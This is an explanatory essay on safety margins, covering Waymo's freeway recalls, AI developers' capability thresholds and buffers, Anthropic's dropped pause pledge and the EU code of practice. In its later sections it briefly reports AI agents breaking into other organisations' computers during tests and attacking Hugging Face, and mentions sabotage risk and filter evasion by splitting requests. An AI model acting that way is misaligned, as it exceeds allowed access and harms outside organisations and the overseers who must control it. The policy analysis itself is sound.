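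Waymo's most persistent trouble has been on freeways, where it began carrying passengers in November 2025. It paused the service in May 2026 and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that by then its cars had entered closed freeway work zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. The recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), attributes this partly to software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". If so, a precaution against one danger led the cars into another, much as when Webb's technicians left nuts loose to protect the sunshield.

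Waymo changed the software and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The company said nobody was hurt on Route 101. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that it later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals.

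None of these hazards was an unknown unknown, since learner drivers study school buses, flooded roads, roadworks and police signals. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that when the freeway service began, Waymo's Pierre Kreitmann said higher speeds would make collisions there more severe. The article also mentions that construction and police activity can differ on freeways, and these two problems led to the ban a year later. Waymo had listed the right hazards but did not know which closures or signals its cars would misread.

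The whole fleet also runs much the same software, so a single flaw can cause failures across the fleet. Regulators estimated that all 3,791 cars in the May recall had the defect. Human drivers make more mistakes, if Waymo's figures are right, but their mistakes vary. Shared software also allows a correction to reach every car. Waymo had an interim update on the whole fleet by 20 April, the day of the San Antonio flood.

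Checking that a correction works takes longer. Suppose cars had entered closed lanes once every 100,000 freeway miles. To be 95% confident that an update has cut that rate to a tenth, Waymo would need about 3 million freeway miles without another case. The company could test the update faster by staging closures on a test track, but its engineers will stage only the kinds they have thought of.

### How cautious should a driverless car be?

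The strongest argument for smaller margins is that a robotaxi can cause harm by being too careful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes only when it will not affect anyone else. In heavy traffic, such a car might wait indefinitely and would confuse the drivers around it. Robotaxis have repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco. During power cuts there in December 2025, Waymo's cars halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026).

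Delay can also lead to more serious crashes if the cars are safer than human drivers. General Motors cited their potential to save lives as a reason to introduce Cruise's service "as soon as possible", though it said that the timing would depend on safety. If Waymo's 95% figure is accurate, its cars would have five serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers have 100. If Waymo left that distance to human drivers while it worked out how to prevent two of the five, there would be 95 more serious crashes. Its improved cars would then have to drive nearly 50 times that distance before the improvement had prevented as many.

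This argument is persuasive for the streets where Waymo built its record. It is much weaker for freeways, where the company had carried passengers for less than a year in total and one car in a closed lane could hit several workers at high speed. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, thinks driverless cars should meet a higher standard than human drivers before they become widespread.

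Rare events also matter more as a car gets better at ordinary driving. Suppose that 95 of the 100 human crashes come from common lapses such as speeding or looking at a phone, and five from strange situations. A robotaxi that prevents all 95 but handles strange situations twice as badly will have ten crashes. That is 90% fewer than the human drivers had, but all ten come from situations that are hard to list or find by testing. As with airline fuel, a long record of ordinary days gives little information about such situations.

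Handling a rare event badly can also eliminate the safety gain from automated driving. Koopman warns that the wrong crash, followed by a poor response, could threaten a company's existence and perhaps the whole industry. Cruise lost its permits and then cut 24% of its staff, so the public lost any safety benefit its cars might have provided in the following months.

How much a precaution disrupts traffic depends on how often the car has to use it. A longer following distance takes up road space constantly. Waiting for a person to check the cameras after a collision takes perhaps a minute, and collisions are rare. Koopman suspects that Cruise programmed its cars to pull over so quickly partly because people had criticised them for blocking streets. If he is right, Cruise gave up a valuable safety margin to avoid very little traffic delay.

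Remote workers can be overwhelmed when many cars stop at once. If 20 workers each need two minutes to check a stopped car, together they clear ten cars a minute. That is enough on an ordinary day, but if a power cut stops 600 cars, the last will wait an hour. A company that relies on remote workers as its reserve therefore has to plan for the most cars that a single event could stop, rather than for the average number of calls.

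Companies and regulators can also add margin by withdrawing only the riskiest part of a service. After the freeway ban, Waymo kept offering rides on city streets, where it was making over half a million trips a week, and kept testing on freeways outside California with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV says it will lift the ban once Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions". It is hard to decide how many miles or staged closures would demonstrate that, since Waymo believed it had corrected the problem when it returned to freeways in July.

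## AI developers' capability thresholds and the buffers below them

Developers of advanced AI models want to detect a dangerous ability before anyone has used it. Several have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. One such threshold is being able to guide someone with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon.

Tests for these abilities are infrequent and imprecise, so developers planned to act on a test result somewhat below the threshold. The gap between that result and the threshold is the buffer. The first company frameworks, in 2023 and 2024, included numerical buffers. Anthropic has since dropped its number, and developers now rely more on treating a model as dangerous when they can't show that it is safe.

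### Why a threshold needs a buffer

Thorough tests take a lot of time and expert work, so developers run them only at intervals. If a model scores just below a threshold on one test, its successor may cross that threshold before the next test.

Tests also tend to underestimate what a model can do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may fail a test by refusing even though it has the knowledge. Someone who stole the model could remove the refusals with a little more training. Anthropic (2023) acknowledged in its first policy that nobody could yet establish a true upper limit on a model's abilities.

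The result depends heavily on how testers use the model. Suppose a tester allows one attempt per task and measures a 20% success rate. A user who can make ten independent attempts at such a task, and can recognise a correct answer, will succeed about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Testers try to draw out a model's full ability, a process they call elicitation, by giving it extra training, better prompts, and tools such as web search. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a research organisation that tests AI models, warns that test results can be far too low without elicitation. People keep finding better prompts and tools after a model's release, so the OpenAI framework quoted by METR treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

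### The first buffers

Developers measured their first buffers in effective compute, which is roughly the computing a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. If a company uses twice as much computing and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning (further training after a model's main training). It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so a model that only just triggered the tests should still need six times as much effective compute to reach the capability threshold.

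The buffer was larger than the test interval so that training could continue during the tests. Suppose a model just misses the trigger, and its developer spends 100 days training a successor with ten times the effective compute. At a steady rate, the successor reaches four times its predecessor's effective compute on day 40, when a test is due. It reaches six times, where the threshold may be, on day 60, so the testers have 20 days to finish.

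Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, left a smaller margin. DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning, with a buffer of the same size. In the example, the test would begin on day 60, just as the model might be reaching the threshold, so the developer would have to stop training during the test to be safe. DeepMind described its schedule as an aim, whereas Anthropic committed to its own. A critical review was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

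OpenAI chose the shortest interval. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's promise to test its most advanced models at every doubling of effective compute during training. In the example, this would mean tests on days 20 and 40.

Frequent tests do not help if the threshold is too high. If a model can already do serious harm below the threshold, even a large buffer may prompt action too late. Another early review, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, approved of OpenAI's decision to tie its plans to test results, but expressed hope that the final version would lower the thresholds.

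Anthropic's first policy also called for a pause in training if a model triggered the tests before its safeguards were ready. Anthropic would then check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already crossed it, Anthropic would lock down access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them.

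### What the current versions keep

Anthropic did not always follow its own rules in the policy's first year. Its review of that year, posted on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), found that one round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal.

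In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in the changelog that testing every three months had forced staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, and that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

| Developer | First framework | Later rule on when to assess |
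|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every 4× effective compute and every 3 months, with a 6× buffer | A report on risks every 3 to 6 months, plus an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model (version 3.4, July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Every 2× effective compute during training | Before releasing a frontier model, and for major internal agents or other changes that could plausibly reach a threshold (version 2, April 2025) |
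| Google DeepMind | Every 6× effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning, with a buffer to match | Before a new frontier model's first external release, and again after a material increase in ability (version 3.0, 2025) |

Some other developers still assess their models at fixed intervals. According to METR's comparison, Microsoft does so at least every six months. The South Korean company Naver aims for every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

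Google DeepMind has updated its framework in the table, and OpenAI plans to update its own. DeepMind published version 3.1 in April 2026, adding a new kind of capability level and stricter security against misuse. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework's governance section as thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement. OpenAI plans to revise its rules after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).

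Anthropic was right that the sixfold figure was not a real measurement. Nobody calculated the aircraft designer's safety factor of 1.5 either, but it has been useful for ninety years. Engineers, however, can load a wing until it breaks, and they have decades of flights to learn from. An AI developer can check the size of a buffer only after a model has crossed the threshold, by comparing that model's effective compute with that of the first model to trigger the tests. Keeping a rough figure and correcting it this way might have been better than having none.

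### How far models advance between tests

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If time horizons double at a steady rate, the growth between two tests is

growth = 2^(interval / doubling time)

Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about four months, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024.

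| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| 4 months | 1.7× | 2.8× |
| 89 days | 2.0× | 4.1× |

At the fastest rate, moving from a three-month to a six-month interval doubles the growth that a buffer has to cover. Growth is uneven because it comes mostly from new models, and a single release can bring several months' worth at once. The length of tasks a model can complete is also only a rough guide to how dangerous it is, because a model may get much better at long programming jobs without learning anything about pathogens.

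A buffer also has to cover errors in the tests. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours and expects horizons to grow 2.8-fold before the next test. Suppose also that the test captures only two-thirds of the model's real ability, a factor of 1.5, and that better tools will later add 30%. Together these factors multiply to about 5.5 (2.8 × 1.5 × 1.3), so the developer should act when the test measures a horizon of about 7.3 hours (40/5.5). With 4.1-fold growth, it should act at about 5 hours.

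Testing at fixed time intervals has the further weakness that tests do not become more frequent as progress speeds up, as they would under a rule based on effective compute. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, or threefold in six months, which is well within the old sixfold buffer. If progress became twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, or ninefold in six months, and a model could pass through the whole buffer between tests. Anthropic treats such a doubling as a sign that AI may have largely taken over AI research, which is one of its thresholds.

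### When a model is too good for the test

METR estimates a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on many tasks, giving the model the same tasks, and fitting a curve of its chance of success against task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The method works well if the tasks include many that the model can do and many that it can't.

The best models now complete most of METR's tasks, and few of the tasks are very long. Suppose a suite had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, and a model had an even chance on each. It would complete four or five about 19% of the time, and none or one equally often, so luck alone could make the model look much better or much worse. If it completed all five, the success curve might not cross 50% within the range of task lengths, and the time horizon would then be an extrapolation.

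For this reason, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks, and reports the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". The readings also depend on choices in the analysis. A correction in March 2026 lowered them by up to 20% for some recent models, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

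If horizons double every four months, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have a successor with a 45-hour horizon six months later. Both would be measured as "at least 16 hours", so a developer with a threshold at 40 hours could not tell which had crossed it.

The developer could still treat "at least 16 hours" as the trigger. That leaves a buffer of 2.5 times (40/16), which a four-month doubling time would use up in a little over five months, even if the test missed nothing. After the first such reading, the developer can't measure how much of the buffer remains. It can write longer tasks, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. If it doesn't, it has to assume the buffer is running out and prepare the safeguards anyway.

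### Classifying a model as dangerous when in doubt

Developers have several times treated a model as if it had crossed a capability threshold without establishing that it had. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against misuse and theft. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons capable of mass casualties. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) explains that Anthropic could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

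OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and use software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) classified the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, even though the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes this as a precaution too.

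The same question arose at OpenAI's top level with GPT-6 Astra. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, but one at the Critical level also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named it the company's first Critical model. If OpenAI had waited until then to pause the work, some of it would presumably have continued under weaker controls for another 25 days.

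These classifications are margins that developers add to a doubtful measurement. To see how much doubt should be enough, let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* the harm if it has and lacks safeguards, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth applying when

*p* > *C* / *H*

If the harm would be 50 times as great as the burden of the safeguards, a developer should apply them once the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 2%. Waiting until it probably has would be far too late. Estimates of the probability and the harm are mostly guesses, but when the harm could be catastrophic, it is reasonable to apply safeguards if the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

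The main drawback of precaution is that filters strict enough to block a terrorist will also block some biologists and people who defend computer networks. Anthropic foresaw this in 2023 and suggested giving vetted groups, such as cancer researchers, access to abilities withheld from everyone else. Precaution was also relatively easy for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had been working on the necessary safeguards since 2023. A developer without safeguards ready would have to delay the release, and so would have a much stronger motive to decide that the evidence was too weak to justify precaution.

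Developers do not always choose the stricter classification. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. As a compromise, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. It had promised such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it did not first have to settle whether the model had reached the threshold.

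A developer can also change the threshold. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat it was worried about. A model now crosses the threshold if it could substitute for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Two weeks later, the *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, though it said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

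A buffer offers little protection if the developer can redefine the threshold as its models approach it. The timing of Anthropic's change does not show that the company was trying to avoid crossing the threshold, and a company should improve a poor definition when it finds one. Anthropic's board has to approve such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, but outside approval would be a stronger check.

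### Dangers that are not on the list

A buffer below a threshold covers a known unknown, because the developer has named the ability but doesn't know when a model will acquire it. Unusually, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also had a section headed "Unknown unknowns". In it, OpenAI said its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep looking for new ones by following research and watching for misuse.

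OpenAI also chose its categories to catch dangers beyond those it named. The initial four were cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy. OpenAI called them "tripwires" and intended them as the smallest set of abilities that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would require. For example, an AI that escaped human control would probably need to act autonomously whatever its purpose, so a test of autonomy could warn of many different plans. American nuclear operators reasoned similarly when they listed what a plant must keep doing instead of everything that might stop it.

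The weakness is the phrase "reasonably envision", because a danger that requires none of the listed abilities would not cross any threshold. The companies also disagree about which abilities to list. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in version 2 of its framework. DeepMind has added manipulation since its first framework, along with the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

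### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A threshold protects people only if the developer acts when a model reaches it. From 2023 Anthropic had a strict rule that it would pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This was a reserve of money and time, like the reserves in a project's budget and schedule. Existing customers would have kept their access to older models during a pause.

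Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the unconditional pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced a "binary trigger" with more flexible responses. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current list of governance commitments does not include any about finances for a pause.

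Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

The argument depends on how much one developer's pause would raise the risk from the others. Suppose five developers each create a 1% chance of catastrophe, or about 5% in total. If one pauses and the others' risk stays the same, the total falls to about 4%. The pause increases the total risk only if the risk from the other four rises by more than a quarter. That could happen if they depend heavily on the paused company's safety research, or if a less careful rival takes its place. It is less likely if the research continues during the pause or if others follow the company's example and slow down. Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of these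 effects.

Anthropic had also considered competition before. Its 2023 policy said that the company should ignore rivals' models when judging whether its own were acceptably safe, to avoid a "race to the bottom". The policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing towards imminent catastrophe. By the company's own account, the situation that worried it in 2026 had not yet arisen, so it gave up the rule before having to sacrifice much to follow it.

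Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it said in its first policy that the policy would probably change, and a company that expects to abandon a promise under pressure is more honest if it says so in advance. But it also said that it expected mostly incremental changes. The pledge to stop was valuable because it would have applied when stopping would have hurt the company, and outsiders can rely much less on a rule that the company can drop at that point.

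OpenAI had allowed itself similar flexibility ten months earlier. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders decide on safeguards and can reject the advice of an internal safety group. A committee of the board oversees their decisions.

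Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither promise would apply in a close race with even one careless competitor, although the pressure to cut safety margins would probably be greatest then.

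Decisions outside those situations are subject to some checks. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. An April 2026 revision clarified that the company can pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It did so that summer, suspending some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

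## The safety margin in the European code of practice for AI models

Developers of the most advanced AI models can rewrite their own safety policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but in the European Union they also have legal duties that they can't change. The EU's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter promise to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, but they have to work out the size of that margin themselves.

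### Legal standing and signatories

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary, though ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as the default way to show compliance with the Act. Developers can also use other methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The legal duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

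The Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act by other means. It also has its own risk framework, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares with the code and other companies' policies.

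### Measure 4.1

The code consists of commitments divided into numbered measures, and the safety margin is in Measure 4.1. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Before applying this measure, a developer lists the systemic risks its model might pose. The list always includes four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

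For each risk, the developer defines tiers, which are levels of model ability similar to the capability thresholds in company policies. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. For risks outside the four, the developer can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The developer must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and why this method works.

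*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls a model's ability an imperfect proxy for risk, but one that is easier to evaluate than risk itself. For example, a model that is good at breaking into computers is more dangerous if anyone can use it than if only ten vetted researchers can, even though it would score the same on a test.

When comparing the model with the tiers, the developer must include a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and accounts for three kinds of uncertainty.

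The first is that the sources of the risk may change, for example because the model improves after the test. A developer might give a released model a web browser or more computing time for each answer, which could let it do things the tested version could not.

The second is error in the assessment. The code's two examples are tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A developer can use the record of past accuracy much as project planners use past overruns. Suppose later testing found a developer's last five models to be 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2 times as capable as it had estimated before release. To get an allowance that would have covered four of the five, the developer would multiply its next estimate by 1.5.

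The third is that safeguards may work less well than expected. A filter might block a direct request for attack software but miss the same request when a user splits it into ten harmless-looking questions.

A developer normally has to bring in independent evaluators as well. If it searches early and finds none who are qualified, it can go ahead without them. But it then has to account for the extra uncertainty, which in effect should mean a wider margin.

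### Measures 4.2 and 7.2

Under Measure 4.2, signatories promise not to continue developing, releasing or using a model unless they have judged its risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or can be expected to become so soon, the developer must act before going further. It can add safeguards, restrict the model, keep it off the market or recall it, and it must reassess the risks. Because the rule also covers risks that are expected to become unacceptable soon, a developer has to act while it still has some margin left.

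Before releasing a model, a developer prepares a "model report" for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify the decision to proceed, give details of the safety margins, and set out the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late from a developer acting in good faith, but the developer must still submit an interim report on time with the details of the margins.

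These measures leave a developer a lot of freedom. The code sets no minimum margin comparable to the aircraft designer's factor of 1.5. It also specifies no unit, so a developer could state its margin as a ratio of test scores, as months of expected progress, or in words. The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which does not help much with choosing a number.

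The developer also chooses the tiers, so it can increase its margin by raising a tier, without making the model any safer. If a model scores 2 on a test and the tier is at 8, the ratio is 4. Moving the tier to 12 raises the ratio to 6.

The code also lacks a proper drawdown rule. An airline captain who expects to land with less than the final reserve of fuel has to declare an emergency, but a developer whose margin is shrinking has no fixed point at which it must tell anyone. The closest equivalent is the list of conditions in the model report, since the developer has to update the report if one of them occurs. This could work well if the developer names a specific test result, but a vague condition such as "a significant increase in ability" would let the company that wants to sell the model decide whether the condition has been met.

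### A hypothetical model report

An invented developer shows how far measurement can go. It uses a cyberattack tier from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code. A model reaches this tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. The developer's tests put its new model at two hours, and it makes three allowances:

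| Line in the report | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | 8 hours | Judgement about which attacks would be too damaging |
| Test result | 2 hours | Measurement |
| Too few test tasks | × 1.7 | Measurement: the 95% range extends up to 3.4 hours |
| Ability that the tests missed | × 1.5 | Partly measurement: the record of the last five models |
| Improvement before the next report | × 1.4 | Judgement about future tools and training |
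| Adjusted result | 7.1 hours | 2 × 1.7 × 1.5 × 1.4 |

The adjusted result is below eight hours, so the developer concludes that it can release the model without the safeguards for that tier. A drawdown rule could be a useful addition, because a later test result of about 2.2 hours would raise the adjusted result to eight.

But the conclusion depends on the expected improvement, which is the least reliable line in the calculation. If the developer had expected a 1.6-fold improvement instead of 1.4-fold, the adjusted result would be 8.2 hours and the model would need the safeguards. Nobody can measure the difference between 1.4 and 1.6 in advance, and the developer has a commercial reason to prefer 1.4.

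Even the 1.5 involves judgement, since the new model may differ from the last five. Later testers of those models may also have had better tools, so the 1.5 may already include some of the improvement that the 1.4 is meant to cover, and the developer could argue for a smaller total. The developer could also drop the 1.7 and use its central estimate, which would give 4.2 hours and an apparently comfortable margin. The code does not specify which of these calculations is right.

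A margin for safeguards is even harder to set. Suppose the developer adds a filter that lets through 1% of malicious requests in a test, or 10 of 1,000. Real attackers will keep trying new methods, so the developer multiplies that rate by five and assumes that 5% will get through. The five is a guess, and if someone finds a trick that beats the filter every time, the true figure will be close to 100%. The developer also can't combine this margin with the other one, because there is no obvious way to convert 5% of requests into hours of expert work.

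The public may never see such a calculation. Signatories only need to publish summaries of their reports if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The current testing rules in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own safety policies contain no numerical buffer.

### Earlier proposals and METR's template

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of ways to manage AI risks, similarly suggests that developers demonstrate a "margin of safety" between the current model and a plausible version with dangerous abilities. Developers would track the margin by testing the model on easier versions of a dangerous task, or on its separate parts. For example, a model that can find a weakness in a program but cannot yet exploit it can do one part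 of a cyberattack.

Gipiškis and colleagues put their catalogue in the public domain so that writers of codes and standards could copy from it, and they had the AI Act in mind. The code's drafters may have taken the margin from the catalogue, but safety margins are common in engineering, so they could also have found the idea elsewhere. The catalogue's version is also narrower. It concerns the distance to a dangerous model, while the code also requires an allowance for safeguards that fail.

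Critical fasteners may have a safety factor of 4 or more, but where such a large margin is impractical, engineers can inspect the part more often or make more pessimistic assumptions. An AI developer with a thin margin could similarly compensate by testing every month. The code partly allows for this by requiring lighter tests at "trigger points" during development, but it doesn't link how often a developer tests to how much margin remains.

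*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes building the margin into the threshold. Developers would set the limit at the point where a model adds "substantially" to a risk, which leaves some room before the increase becomes "severe". This approach is simple, but someone still has to decide what counts as "substantial".

METR's template stays close to the code. In its summary, developers commit to "appropriate safety margins" and apply them "based on uncertainty levels". This is sensible, since a less certain measurement needs a larger margin. But a company that copied only this wording would not be committing to a specific margin for any given level of uncertainty.

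### Looking for unlisted risks

The margin in Measure 4.1 applies to the risks a developer has identified and to the overall risk. It may help when an identified harm comes about in an unexpected way, such as through a new way of using a model for hacking. It gives no direct protection against a kind of harm the developer has not identified.

Other parts of the code make it more likely that someone will notice such a harm. Tests must include open-ended work to look for unexpected behaviour, not only scoring on set tasks. Developers organise this testing around risks already on their list, so it is best suited to finding surprises within those risks.

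Monitoring after release can reveal further risks. Developers might collect reports from users, pay people who find faults, or watch public forums for new uses of a model. They also have to give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and generally can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days. They then use what they learn from monitoring, accidents and near misses to draw up the next list of risks.

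This is early detection, so it works only if a new danger first appears in a mild form. Monitoring the market would also miss a model that escapes during a test before its release.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could also recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

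So far the Commission has mostly asked for information, sending its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into requests about safety and security and requests about copyright and training data, which went to more than 30 companies. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties.

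OpenAI and Anthropic attracted particular attention because their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. On 6 November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. A safety margin based on a company's record of past incidents will be too small if the record is incomplete.

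In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

Any case may depend on whether the Act covers accidents during testing, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this leaves the Commission without authority over testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The code is clearer, because its signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's development. But it is voluntary, and a fine would have to be based on the Act.

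### Too vague or too burdensome?

Some campaigners think the system relies too heavily on what companies say about themselves. In November 2026 The Future Society and two other groups urged EU leaders to enforce the rules fully and to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The hypothetical report above supports their concern, because an official who reads "× 1.4" can't tell whether the figure is reasonable without technical staff and access to the model. The code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people for this kind of work.

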